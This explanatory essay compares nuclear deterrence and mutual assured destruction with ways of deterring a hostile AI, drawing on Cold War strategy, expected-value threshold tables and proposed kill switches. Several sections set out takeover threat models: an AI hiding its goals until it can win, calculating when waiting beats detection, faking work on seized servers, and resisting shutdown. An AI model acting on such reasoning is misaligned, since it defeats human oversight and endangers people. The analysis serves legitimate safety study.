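# Nuclear deterrence and mutual assured destruction as an analogy for relations between humans and AI

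## How nuclear deterrence works and how it is applied to humans and AI

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear retaliation. Its best-known form is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two opponents could each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, so neither can attack and expect to survive. The United States and the Soviet Union were in or near this condition for much of the Cold War, and they never went to war with each other. How much MAD contributed to that peace is still disputed. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write only that the peace "arguably relied in part" on MAD in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*.

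Writers on advanced AI have borrowed the idea of nuclear deterrence to ask whether people and an AI system whose goals conflicted with theirs would both hold back, as Washington and Moscow did, if each could do the other grave harm. Answering this first requires understanding how the nuclear balance worked, because owning terrible weapons was never enough to produce it.

### Why a force has to survive

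In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, argued that most Western commentators were badly wrong to believe that two nuclear powers would deter each other more or less automatically. He took up the journalist Richard Rovere's remark that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. That is true if the ten bombs reach their targets, but a sensible enemy would attack the bombers first. Wohlstetter estimated that even a bomber at its own separate site, in a shelter that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, had about one chance in a million of surviving the attack.

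Strategists since then have distinguished a first strike, an opening attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to hit back, from a second-strike capability, a force that would survive such an attack and could still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Only a second-strike capability deters. A country that keeps its bombers on a few airfields within its enemy's easy reach may have enough bombs to ruin that enemy and still deter nothing. In one way it is worse off than a country with no bombs, because the enemy has reason to fear the bombers and can remove the danger by attacking before they take off.

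Wohlstetter saw this fault in the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was then preparing to station in Europe. They would stand close to the Soviet Union, apparently without blast shelters, and their liquid-oxygen fuel could not be kept in the missile for long, which limited how quickly they could respond. They were unlikely to be much use after a Soviet attack but could be very useful in an American first strike, so a Soviet planner might infer that they were meant for one. Wohlstetter wrote that such a force "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war."

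When both sides are exposed in this way, each can reasonably hope to survive only by attacking first. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, a chapter of a book first published in 1960, compared this to a gunfight in a Western, where whoever shoots first survives. If each gunman could instead be sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain anything by shooting first. Schelling called a balance of terror stable if each side could still retaliate after the other had attacked.

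Schelling accepted some odd conclusions from this reasoning. A crude weapon that can kill a city's population but cannot hit a missile silo is defensive, since its owner has no reason to use it first, while a very accurate missile is more dangerous. The United States should look hard for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found such a method, but hope that none exists. It should even want Soviet submarines to be safe, because an enemy that does not fear losing its forces has less reason to fire them in a hurry. Schelling compared the arrangement to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with entire populations as the hostages.

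A nuclear force that can survive an attack also gives a government time to check whether an alarm is real, because the government knows its missiles will still be there in an hour. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* calls for forces that do not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when a warning comes in.

Surviving the attack is only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force also has to run for years in peacetime without ruinous cost or accidents. Somebody has to decide to retaliate and get the order out. The weapons then have to reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation. A force that fails at any one of these hurdles fails altogether, and an improvement at one often makes another harder. For example, a submarine hides well, but its commanders may have trouble reaching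 it by radio. Shelters alone could greatly increase the number of weapons needed. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that good shelters would raise the number to about sixty, and deep rock shelters might raise it to more than a thousand.

The list applies to AI with little change. To carry out a threat to shut down an AI system if it attacked them, people would have to be alive, in contact with one another, in agreement, and able to reach the machines after the attack.

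### Punishment, denial and the timing of an attack

Wohlstetter and Schelling described deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by threatening harm in return, as the threat of prison does. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, as a locked door does. Nuclear weapons made denial nearly hopeless for cities. Schelling noted that an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a single large bomb would be a discouraging prospect, but one that kept a large fraction of the defender's own bombers alive could guarantee ruinous retaliation. Against a hostile AI system, denial would mean guarding computers, money and weapons so well that an attempt to take control would probably fail, and punishment would mean threatening to destroy something the system wants to keep.

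Deterrence by punishment requires more of the parties than deterrence by denial. According to Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), whoever makes the threat has to know what the adversary treasures and fears. The adversary has to understand which action will bring on the harm and believe that holding back will avert it, since certain death "gives him no choice." Their interests also cannot be wholly opposed, because if each gained exactly what the other lost, they would have no bargain to strike. Schelling gave the example of a motorist who forces his way through a junction by risking a collision. This works only if the other driver values his car and limbs, so Schelling added that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." That exception did not matter for deterring Soviet leaders, but it raises a question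 about AI. An AI system with goals is not quite an unmanned vehicle, since destroying it might well frustrate those goals, but it is unclear whether this gives people the same hold over it as fear gives them over a driver.

A side attacks preemptively when it believes the other is about to strike, and preventively when it expects the other to be stronger later. Some Americans urged a preventive war around 1950, while the Soviet arsenal was still small. Secure second-strike forces remove most of the motive for preemption, including the motive that builds when each side worries that the other will strike out of fear, because striking first no longer prevents retaliation. They protect less well against preventive attack, since a side that expects to lose its second-strike capability in a few years may prefer to act while it still has it. Preventive attack is the greater worry in a contest with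 AI systems that keep improving.

### How much damage is enough

Planners need to put a number on "unacceptable damage" before they can build a force to inflict it, and Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, supplied one. In a speech on *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) defined assured destruction as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor "even after absorbing a surprise first strike." The ability also had to be credible, meaning the enemy must believe that the weapons would work and that Americans would use them. An attacker would face "the certainty of suicide."

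The planners set the threshold at destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* takes its figures from Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, two former officials who had worked on them. Retaliating with a hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. Beyond that, each further warhead added much less destruction for its cost. Enthoven and Smith called the threshold a "judgment" by McNamara that the President, Congress and apparently the public accepted.

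Strategists disagreed about how much harm would deter the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter pointed out that the country had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and recovered extremely well. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether a guarantee of, say, ten million Russian deaths would deter at all. The level of harm needed was therefore an educated guess, even between human governments that all understood what the destruction of a city meant. With an AI system, people would also have to guess what kind of harm would deter it.

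### When a first strike pays

A short calculation shows how these pieces fit together. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a different problem, a race between rivals to build highly capable AI, but gives a simple model of a nuclear standoff for contrast. Let V be the prize for a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike disarms the defender, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I the cost of attacking in either case. The attacker gains V with probability π and loses D with probability 1 − π, so the expected value of attacking is

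πV − (1 − π)D − I.

Tan sets the value of waiting at zero: nobody attacks, and things stay as they are. Attacking therefore pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1, the smallest prize that would justify an attack comes out as follows.

| Chance of disarming the defender (π) | Threshold when D = 100 | Threshold when D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 1,810 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.9 | about 12 | about 23 |
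| 0.99 | about 2 | about 3 |

Doubling the damage roughly doubles the threshold in most rows. If the force becomes vulnerable, so that π rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the threshold falls by a factor of about 75. To make up for that through destructive power alone, the defender would need to threaten more than eighty times as much damage. These figures illustrate Wohlstetter's complaint about Rovere's ten bombers.

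The model's weak point is its assumption that waiting is worth zero to the attacker. Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence "is a matter of comparative risks", and a government that faces defeat in a smaller war, a revolt among its allies or an attack by its enemy expects to lose something by waiting. If waiting is worth W, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)D + W) / π. For an attacker who expects to lose 50 by doing nothing, W = −50. With D = 100, the threshold then falls from 102 to 2 at π = 0.5, but only from 910 to 410 at π = 0.1. A force that will probably survive therefore still deters a fairly desperate opponent, while one with an even chance of surviving does not.

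The model also assumes that a failed strike brings retaliation. If the attacker thinks the defender might not retaliate, D shrinks in proportion, which is why McNamara cared so much about credibility. All the quantities are the attacker's own valuations. If an AI system valued controlling the world at 1,000 on this scale, a one-in-ten chance of success would be enough for it to strike.

### Unequal arsenals

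The size of the attacker's arsenal relative to the defender's affects the threshold only through π. Nuclear stability depended on having arsenals that could survive an attack, and had little to do with whether they were equal. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara reported that in 1966 the United States had 934 launchers for intercontinental missiles against the Soviet Union's 310 to 364, 512 for missiles on submarines against 121 to 136, and 600 heavy bombers against 150 to 165. The Soviet Union was catching up in land-based missiles but would remain far behind in the rest. Even so, McNamara estimated that if the United States struck first in 1971, Soviet retaliation would kill 28 per cent of Americans. He rejected trying to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, because it would be enormously expensive and probably infeasible.

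The number of weapons matters when the enemy knows where they are. Schelling supposed that a defender needs a hundred missiles left over to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave the defender with fewer than a hundred, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Large fixed forces on both sides can therefore be more stable than small ones, because cheating or racing ahead by a modest amount gains nothing. Concealment can achieve the same result with fewer weapons. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

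That leaves room for what strategists call a minimum deterrent, a small force able to do an attacker more damage than the victim is worth. The French general Pierre Gallois argued in 1958 that a few bombs and a few carriers would be enough to protect a threatened country. Wohlstetter agreed that a minor power could deter with less than a superpower needed, but doubted that its weapons would survive an attack from close by. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a comment on Wohlstetter's paper, went much further, concluding that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal."

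Britain and France each hold a few hundred warheads, against several thousand each for the United States and Russia. Each also keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, which largely answers Wohlstetter's doubt. China had a small force before it had a survivable one. In his memorandum, McNamara expected no Chinese intercontinental missile before the mid-1970s and dismissed China's one missile submarine, which would take 40 to 45 days to reach American waters and which the US Navy could sink. China therefore had no second-strike capability against the United States. It later acquired one with mobile missiles and better submarines, while its arsenal remained a small fraction of the American one for decades.

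No one has attempted a disarming strike on any of the three. This is only weak evidence that their arsenals deterred one, since Britain and France also had an American alliance behind them and perhaps no enemy ever came close to trying. The logic is stronger than the historical evidence. It implies that people would not have to match an AI system's strength to deter it, but they would need some way of hurting it that it could not be confident of removing first.

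### Which AI systems, and which conflict

Deterrence makes sense only for AI systems that are goal-directed, capable of strategy and in conflict with people. A goal-directed system pursues outcomes over time and does more than answer when asked. A system capable of strategy considers how people would respond when it chooses its actions. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want, and a rogue AI operates outside human control and against human interests. A program that crashes a power grid because of a coding error cannot be deterred, and if a criminal uses a program to crash the grid, the criminal is the one to deter.

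An advanced AI system might have a will of its own, which would make it a party to the standoff as well as a weapon in it. The nuclear age has no close precedent for this. Even the Cold War nightmare of a doomsday device going off by mistake concerned "a rudimentary object", according to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the United States Military Academy.

Two related debates use much of the same vocabulary. One is about deterrence between states over AI, including whether fear of a shared disaster would stop rival governments from rushing to build dangerous systems. Tan argues that it would not, because a disaster would hit a country whether it waited or went ahead, and so gives it no reason to wait. The other debate is about AI inside nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues expect that countries afraid of losing their second-strike capability will be the most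 willing to accept risky automation, and note that machine learning might help an attacker find mobile missiles. In both debates, human governments make the threats and decide whether to hold back. An AI system might not hold back even if deterrence among states worked perfectly.

### The conditions behind the nuclear balance

During the Cold War, survivable weapons deterred attack under favourable conditions. There were few parties, everyone knew who they were, and each had a fair idea of the others' forces. Leaders feared death and usually had some time to decide, and the balance of forces changed slowly. None of these conditions held completely.

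Each side had incomplete knowledge of the other's forces. According to the Modern War Institute, weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. The institute doubts that there will be a comparable way to detect the first superintelligent AI, one that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Planners also created some of the time available for decisions. Under the American "fail-safe" procedure, bombers that took off on a warning turned back unless they received a definite order to continue, so they would return after a false alarm even if their radios failed.

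Slow change, meaning change slow enough for the other side to build a response, is the most doubtful item. Wohlstetter thought that nuclear technology was "changing with fantastic speed." But he wrote in the same paper that the American strategic force changed more slowly than people generally realised, and McNamara expected to see certain new Soviet missile programmes about three years before they reached significant numbers.

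| Between nuclear powers | Between humans and AI systems |
|---|---|
| A handful of states, each with a government that could order an attack or call one off | Who could make and keep a bargain for humanity? Is an AI system one party or many, when whoever copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has copied the system? |
| Each side could count most of the other's weapons | Could people tell what an AI system is able to do, and could it tell what people could still do to it? |
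| Hours of warning for bombers and about half an hour for long-range missiles | Would people notice an attack, and agree on a response, before it was over? |
| Leaders stood to lose their lives, their families and their countries | Is there anything whose loss would weigh with an AI system as death weighs with people? |
| New weapons took years to build | Would any balance last long enough for either side to rely on it? |

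These conditions are not equally important. A well-hidden force can deter with little warning time, and even amid rapid change, though with more danger of a mistake. Nothing can substitute for fear of loss. In the threshold, D is the damage as the attacker values it, so D is zero for an AI system indifferent to anything people could destroy. The threshold then falls to I/π, which at π = 0.1 is a drop from 910 to 10. Threats of punishment would add nothing, but denial would still help, because a stronger defence lowers π and increases the effort an attack requires.

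## The case that mutual vulnerability could keep the peace

Several writers have proposed ways to give an AI system something to lose. They argue that people could deter a hostile system without being able to defeat it, as long as attacking them would serve its goals less well than leaving them alone. In the retaliation version of this idea, people keep the means to destroy what AI systems need, and use them if a system attacks. In the dependence version, AI systems could not outlive the people who run power plants, chip factories and data centres, so nobody would have to decide to retaliate.

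The published case is thin and consists mostly of short essays and forum posts. A better-known plan for adapting MAD to AI concerns rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that these states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking sole dominance in AI.

### Retaliation after human extinction

An AI system that could kill everyone might leave no one to retaliate. One proposal, posted as a question on an internet forum, was to station a few astronauts on an asteroid with no regular contact with Earth. If they saw the lights on Earth go out, they would launch "grey goo", hypothetical self-copying machines that consume everything around them, to stop the AI from completing its goal. Like a missile submarine, the asteroid base is meant to survive a first strike so that it can retaliate. The poster reasoned that if MAD had kept humans in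 check, it should also work on more rational agents.

The replies found three faults. An AI system able to kill everyone on Earth could probably also defeat the mechanism. It could instead satisfy the mechanism's sensor by keeping the lights on while doing as it liked with the rest of the planet. The mechanism might also go off by accident and end the world itself.

Other proposals try to make the trigger harder to remove. *Strategies to prevent AI annihilation* proposes implanting dead man's switches in randomly chosen people before a superintelligent AI exists. The switches would respond to deaths that are improbable in ordinary life but likely in an AI attack, and set off nuclear bombs or electromagnetic pulse devices that destroy electronics. An AI system that did not know who carried the switches would have to keep everyone safe.

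*More thoughts on the human AGI war* suggests a threat that does not involve ruining the Earth. Developers would make an AI system value some easily destroyed object above everything else, such as a painting of a trash can kept on the moon, and the painting would burn if enough switch holders on Earth gave the signal. The writer immediately saw that the system could kidnap the switch holders, keep them alive in comas and kill everyone else. A switch holder's pulse, like the city lights the astronauts see, is only a sign that humanity is all right, and an AI system can maintain that sign without keeping humanity safe.

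*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the idea its longest treatment. It proposes building the means of retaliation into the world's computers. Security hardware, physically separate from each device's main processor, would let people wipe out one AI system or all of them. People would also know in advance which machines they had to destroy physically. Dead man's switches would fire if anyone tampered with them or if no humans were left. AI systems could leave backups in a shelter, from which people might later revive them.

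The shelter addresses Schelling's requirement that the threatened party believe good behaviour will spare it. But a system that expected people to revive its backup after a failed attack would have little to fear, so the shelter would have to exclude any system that attacked. The scheme also relies on unbreakable encryption and on hardware that the world's devices do not yet have.

### Dependence on living people

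The dependence version requires no act of retaliation. If everyone vanished today, AI systems would run only until the power failed or a part that nobody could replace wore out. Supporters compare this to a grenade with its pin already pulled, which explodes if the person holding it dies. Because the attack itself harms the attacker, there is no separate retaliation that could fail at one of Wohlstetter's hurdles. A false alarm also does no harm, because it sets nothing off.

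AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has made the best short argument for this version. It was responding to a scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which everybody on Earth falls over dead within the same second. AI Impacts argued that the AI would not win either, because nobody would be left to repair the power grid or make its chips. It called killing everyone "suicide for the TAI", or transformative AI, a system powerful enough to change the world profoundly.

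AI Impacts granted that such a system might learn to do the work itself, but pointed out that much of the knowledge behind chipmaking is unwritten and passes from engineer to engineer through apprenticeship. To be confident of its skills, the system would have to practise by making semiconductors and maintaining a grid, which people would notice far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. If it skipped the practice, it would be risking its future on untested skills. It could instead try to enslave or persuade the skilled workers, but it would have to succeed with nearly all of them, across many countries.

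Tan's calculation can express this if π stands for the chance that an attack succeeds and the AI system can then keep itself running. Suppose a system is certain that it could kill everyone but has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping itself running afterwards. Then π is 0.1, and with D = 100 the prize would have to exceed 910 to justify an attack. The threshold is the same for a nuclear attacker with a one-in-ten chance of disarming its enemy, so the system's overwhelming military superiority gives it no advantage over that attacker.

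Patience helps an AI system that still needs people. A reader's comment on *The AI apocalypse myth* describes how such a system could persuade people to build general-purpose robots, use the robots for maintenance and power generation, have them build a factory for more robots, and kill everyone "once it can do without them." Until the last step, this could look like ordinary business, and the people paying for it might be glad of the results. That weakens AI Impacts' point about practice, because people may see an AI system running a chip factory and not recognise it as practice for doing without them. A commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI system would need people for some time, but thought the post had overstated the difficulties by leaving out how a system trying to solve them would go about it.

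AI's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts, so those who see it as a safeguard want to prolong it. They would delay handing critical infrastructure over to AI systems, control where AI chips are made and used, and design data centres that cannot run without human intervention. Delaying the handover of infrastructure is more demanding than it sounds, because a rogue AI would need to control only enough of the economy to survive and grow without depending on people.

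A fairly simple device could make a data centre depend on people. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* proposes powering a cluster of AI chips through a switch on a mechanical timer, which cuts the current unless a person resets it. If the timer were set to a week, for example, a system that seized the building would have a week to find a way round it. The writer concedes that a superintelligence could get round any switch people built, and recommends the device for the less capable systems that come before one. A commenter objected that the switch does nothing about copies on other machines. The writer replied that a system that lost most of its chips would immediately become less capable, which is a reason to fit switches early and widely but does not answer the objection.

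### The price of leaving people alone

Both versions rest on a comparison between attack and peace, and supporters have a reason to think peace could require few resources. According to *Strategies to prevent AI annihilation*, a resource-rich superintelligence could keep every human alive and happy with far fewer resources than a fleet of space probes would take. If that is right, the threatened loss only has to exceed what the system would use to spare people, so it need not be terrible.

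In the calculation, V is how much more the AI system would gain by attacking than by remaining at peace. If people use only a small share of the resources it wants, V is small, and even a poor deterrent may be enough, as with a small country's minimum deterrent.

This version of deterrence assumes, however, that people would let the AI system achieve most of its goals. People who mean to retrain it, confine it or switch it off hinder it far more than their use of food and electricity does. The poster who proposed the asteroid had argued that a system facing enough threats would find it simpler to finish its task without killing anybody. He ran into difficulty when he imagined a system told to calculate an extremely distant digit of pi. If it was certain that people would interrupt the calculation, it might prefer to take on fifty separate threats, however poor its chances. A threat of destruction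 does little to deter a system that already expects people to stop it. People would therefore have to offer the system a peace it can accept, even if they dislike its goals.

### Many independent triggers

The system also has to believe that the threatened damage would happen. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* recommends that people put every trigger in place before a highly capable AI exists, assume that it will know about all of them, and then give up the power to change them. If people kept that power, the AI could deceive or frighten them into removing the triggers. Giving it up makes the threat more credible but also prevents people from correcting a mistake. Bluffing is unlikely to work, because an AI that had read about the triggers would probably also have read that they were never installed.

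The most promising answer to the objection that a strong enough AI would disable the trigger is to use many different triggers. This has a nuclear precedent in NATO, which says that Britain, France and the United States contribute to deterrence by deciding separately, because an adversary has to predict how each will respond. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects resilient infrastructure and credible containment plans to add similarly to an AI system's uncertainty.

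Suppose an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one trigger and a single surviving trigger does the full damage. If the triggers are independent, the system's chance of disabling all n of them is 0.9^n. The last column of the table adds a 20 per cent chance that one trick disables every trigger at once. As before, D = 100 and I = 1.

| Number of triggers | Chance of disabling all, if independent | Prize needed to justify an attack | Prize needed if one trick might disable all |
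|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | about 12 | about 10 |
| 10 | 35% | about 190 | about 111 |
| 20 | 12% | about 731 | about 240 |
| 50 | 0.5% | about 19,500 | about 395 |

Fifty mediocre triggers deter extremely well if they are independent. If they share a weakness, the threshold can never rise above 405, however many triggers people add. That weakness might be a common software component, a signal that all the sensors rely on, or the people in charge, if the AI system could persuade them to stand down. A few triggers that work on different principles would therefore be worth more than dozens of copies of one design. Each added trigger could also go off by accident.

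### Something to lose

A threat can influence an AI system even if the system does not feel fear as a person would. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that penalties can work on an agent that merely behaves as though it has goals. If the agent reliably steers towards some outcome, whoever can block that outcome can influence it.

AI Impacts also argued that a system with long-term goals has a reason to survive, because it has to be around to pursue them. A system without such goals might not care about its own destruction, but it would also have much less reason to seize the world's resources. The long-term goals that make a system dangerous would therefore also make it possible to deter. This is probably the best argument that mutual vulnerability could keep the peace, though it does not cover every system. AI Impacts noted that some people commit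 murder-suicide, and a system might also accept destruction if it expected a copy or a successor to carry on its work.

Some proposals would leave less to chance by designing AI systems to want to survive. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* raises an objection to its own proposal of this kind, which is that developers who could reliably instil one overriding preference might as well instil a preference for not killing humans. The reply is that self-preservation is easier to specify than human values, on which people do not agree. This does not really answer the objection, because a preference for not killing humans is much simpler than human values as a whole.

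*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns, however, that a system with a strong drive to preserve itself might resist shutdown or hide its defects. Such a system would have more to lose from a threat, and therefore a stronger motive to remove that threat. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume for safety's sake that a superintelligence would want to survive, since nobody can know beforehand. That assumption is cautious when planning how to switch the system off but optimistic when relying on deterrence, because a threat to its survival may not deter a system that doesn't care about surviving.

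### Whether a calculating opponent is easier to deter

The asteroid poster's remark about rational agents points to an advantage AI systems could have over human leaders. A frightened leader may misread a warning, lash out in anger or refuse to back down for fear of looking weak. An AI system that calmly compared outcomes would do none of this, and might take even a small chance of ruin seriously. But it would also attack as soon as it calculated that attacking was the better option, whereas a human leader might still hold back out of horror.

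Present-day models give this hope little support. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance, and when each side found the other's threats credible, conflict sped up. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. They often used tactical nuclear weapons, but a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once.

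*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested punishment more directly, in a simulated town where AI agents could steal, assault one another and set fires. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A rule that blocked harmful actions before they took effect kept crime at zero, which is a success for denial. However, the researchers had helped design the blocking system. The main offender's prompt had also encouraged conflict, so that agent may have been following instructions.

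Neither experiment threatened anything that the models demonstrably valued for themselves, so neither can show how a system would respond to losing its own goals. Payne's most useful result here is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other details may have contributed. Still, the pattern matches what the calculation predicts for a player that expects to lose by waiting, and an AI system that knew its developers planned to replace it next month would also face a deadline.

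## The case that no threat would restrain a much stronger AI

People who replied to the asteroid plan had already spotted its main weakness, which is that a strong enough AI system could remove the threat before attacking. The best-known pessimists about AI base their case on this point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a version of it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it most starkly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They all expect a capable AI system with hostile goals to hide them and behave well while it is weak, and to attack only once it can win.

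### Waiting until the attack is safe

Such a system would wait until it had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could take control of the world against all opposition. In nuclear terms, its opponents would have no second-strike capability. They might still own thousands of warheads, but the system could destroy the warheads, block the order to fire, or survive the explosions.

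Bostrom imagined an AI that cooperates during a covert phase, because good behaviour keeps people from switching it off, and then turns against them in an open phase. He called this change a "treacherous turn". The AI might begin the open phase by eliminating people and any automatic systems they had built to resist it, and dead man's switches would be an obvious target.

Tan's calculation shows why the system would gain by waiting. Suppose control of the world is worth 1,000 to the system, with D = 100 and I = 1 as before. An attack with a 50 per cent chance of success is worth 449, and one with a 99 per cent chance is worth 988. Suppose also that the system's chance is 50 per cent today, that it expects to reach 99 per cent later, and that it would lose 100 if people caught it and shut it down in the meantime. It then does better to wait if its chance of escaping detection is above about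 50 per cent. If its chance of success today were only 10 per cent, it would do better to wait even if its chance of escaping detection were barely over 10 per cent.

The threat of retaliation makes an early attack less attractive. But once π reaches 1, D drops out of the threshold, and any prize larger than the cost of attacking is enough to justify an attack. Until then, people could not easily tell whether their threats had deterred a system or it was waiting for a better opportunity. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that the wait could be very long, because an AI system need not age and could gather resources and influence with little opposition. A system that expected its developers to replace it soon would have less reason to wait.

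An actor with a decisive advantage may choose not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although it had few bombs at first and could not have been sure of winning. Bostrom considered this precedent but was not reassured, because much of what restrains human organisations, such as a dislike of huge gambles and the difficulty of keeping their own members in line, might be missing in an AI system. Any restraint would then have to come from the system's own goals, because its opponents could not impose it.

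### An attack nobody recognises

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their chapter on a conflict with superintelligent AI "We'd Lose". Its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with such systems "a dicey affair". They do not claim to know how the AI would win. Another page on the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares predicting the AI's behavior to playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

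However, chess gives both players the same pieces, and a player given enough extra pieces can beat any opponent. People start with nearly all the world's land, factories and weapons. The comparison therefore supports the prediction only if skill can make up for that head start, or if people give those resources away.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, describes a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which a superintelligent AI releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so people turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possibility among many. In a case like this, a threat to retaliate would be little use, because people would not know they had been attacked and would probably be building more data centres for the AI responsible.

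The system might kill people without intending an attack. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." This weakens the hope that a superintelligence would spare people because doing so would take few resources, since a system that neither fears people nor cares about them has no reason to give up even those.

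### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. He supposed that training the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on how to run more copies on the same machines.

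These figures are rough, and Karnofsky took the possibility of a shutdown seriously. If everyone realised what the AI systems were planning, people could attack the few places that held most of the servers. The systems would therefore need a safe place to run computers and build equipment, which the essay calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies might rent the site so that it looked like ordinary property, or the systems might take over a company's servers while faking the work they were supposed to be doing. In time the systems could acquire enough weapons and allies that people would hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

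At that point something like nuclear deterrence would exist, but it would protect the AI systems. They would have a minimum deterrent, so people would hold back while the AI systems grew stronger, and people would eventually be defeated even though each side was vulnerable to the other.

The essay assumes that AI systems would cooperate with one another against people. It relies on this large assumption to answer the objection that AI systems belonging to many companies and governments would keep one another in check. Copies of a single model might well cooperate, but rival models with different goals would have reasons to betray each other. Karnofsky set out to show that a united attack could succeed, and left for later essays the question of why the systems would unite.

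### Where the analogy stops applying

Once the weaker side can no longer seriously harm the stronger, MAD gives no reason to expect the stronger side to hold back. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who uses models of war to study conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability, concedes that this applies to much stronger systems. Such a system would be like people who step on an ant-hill without considering whether the ants could win or whether to offer them terms.

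Ants are also a common example in arguments about whether an AI system would trade with people. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, calls it "broadly wrong" to say that people don't trade with ants simply because ants are weak and have nothing to offer. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning inside pipes, if people could explain to them what they wanted. An AI system could tell people what it wanted. Their usefulness might then give it a reason to keep them alive, but it would not restore their ability to threaten the system.

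### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

Critics reply that a superintelligence would still have to act in the physical world. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists limits that apply to any intelligence. No signal travels faster than light, and computation uses energy. Building things takes time, and experiments on living things or economies cannot be sped up unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them. Measurements are never perfectly precise, some problems need more computation than anyone could supply, and no procedure can settle certain questions in logic.

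*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that reliable information is also scarce, and that gathering it takes people, robots and instruments working together. On this view, no independent AI system could make up for their absence with more computation. If that is right, a system planning a disarming strike might lack the facts it most needed, such as the location of every missile submarine.

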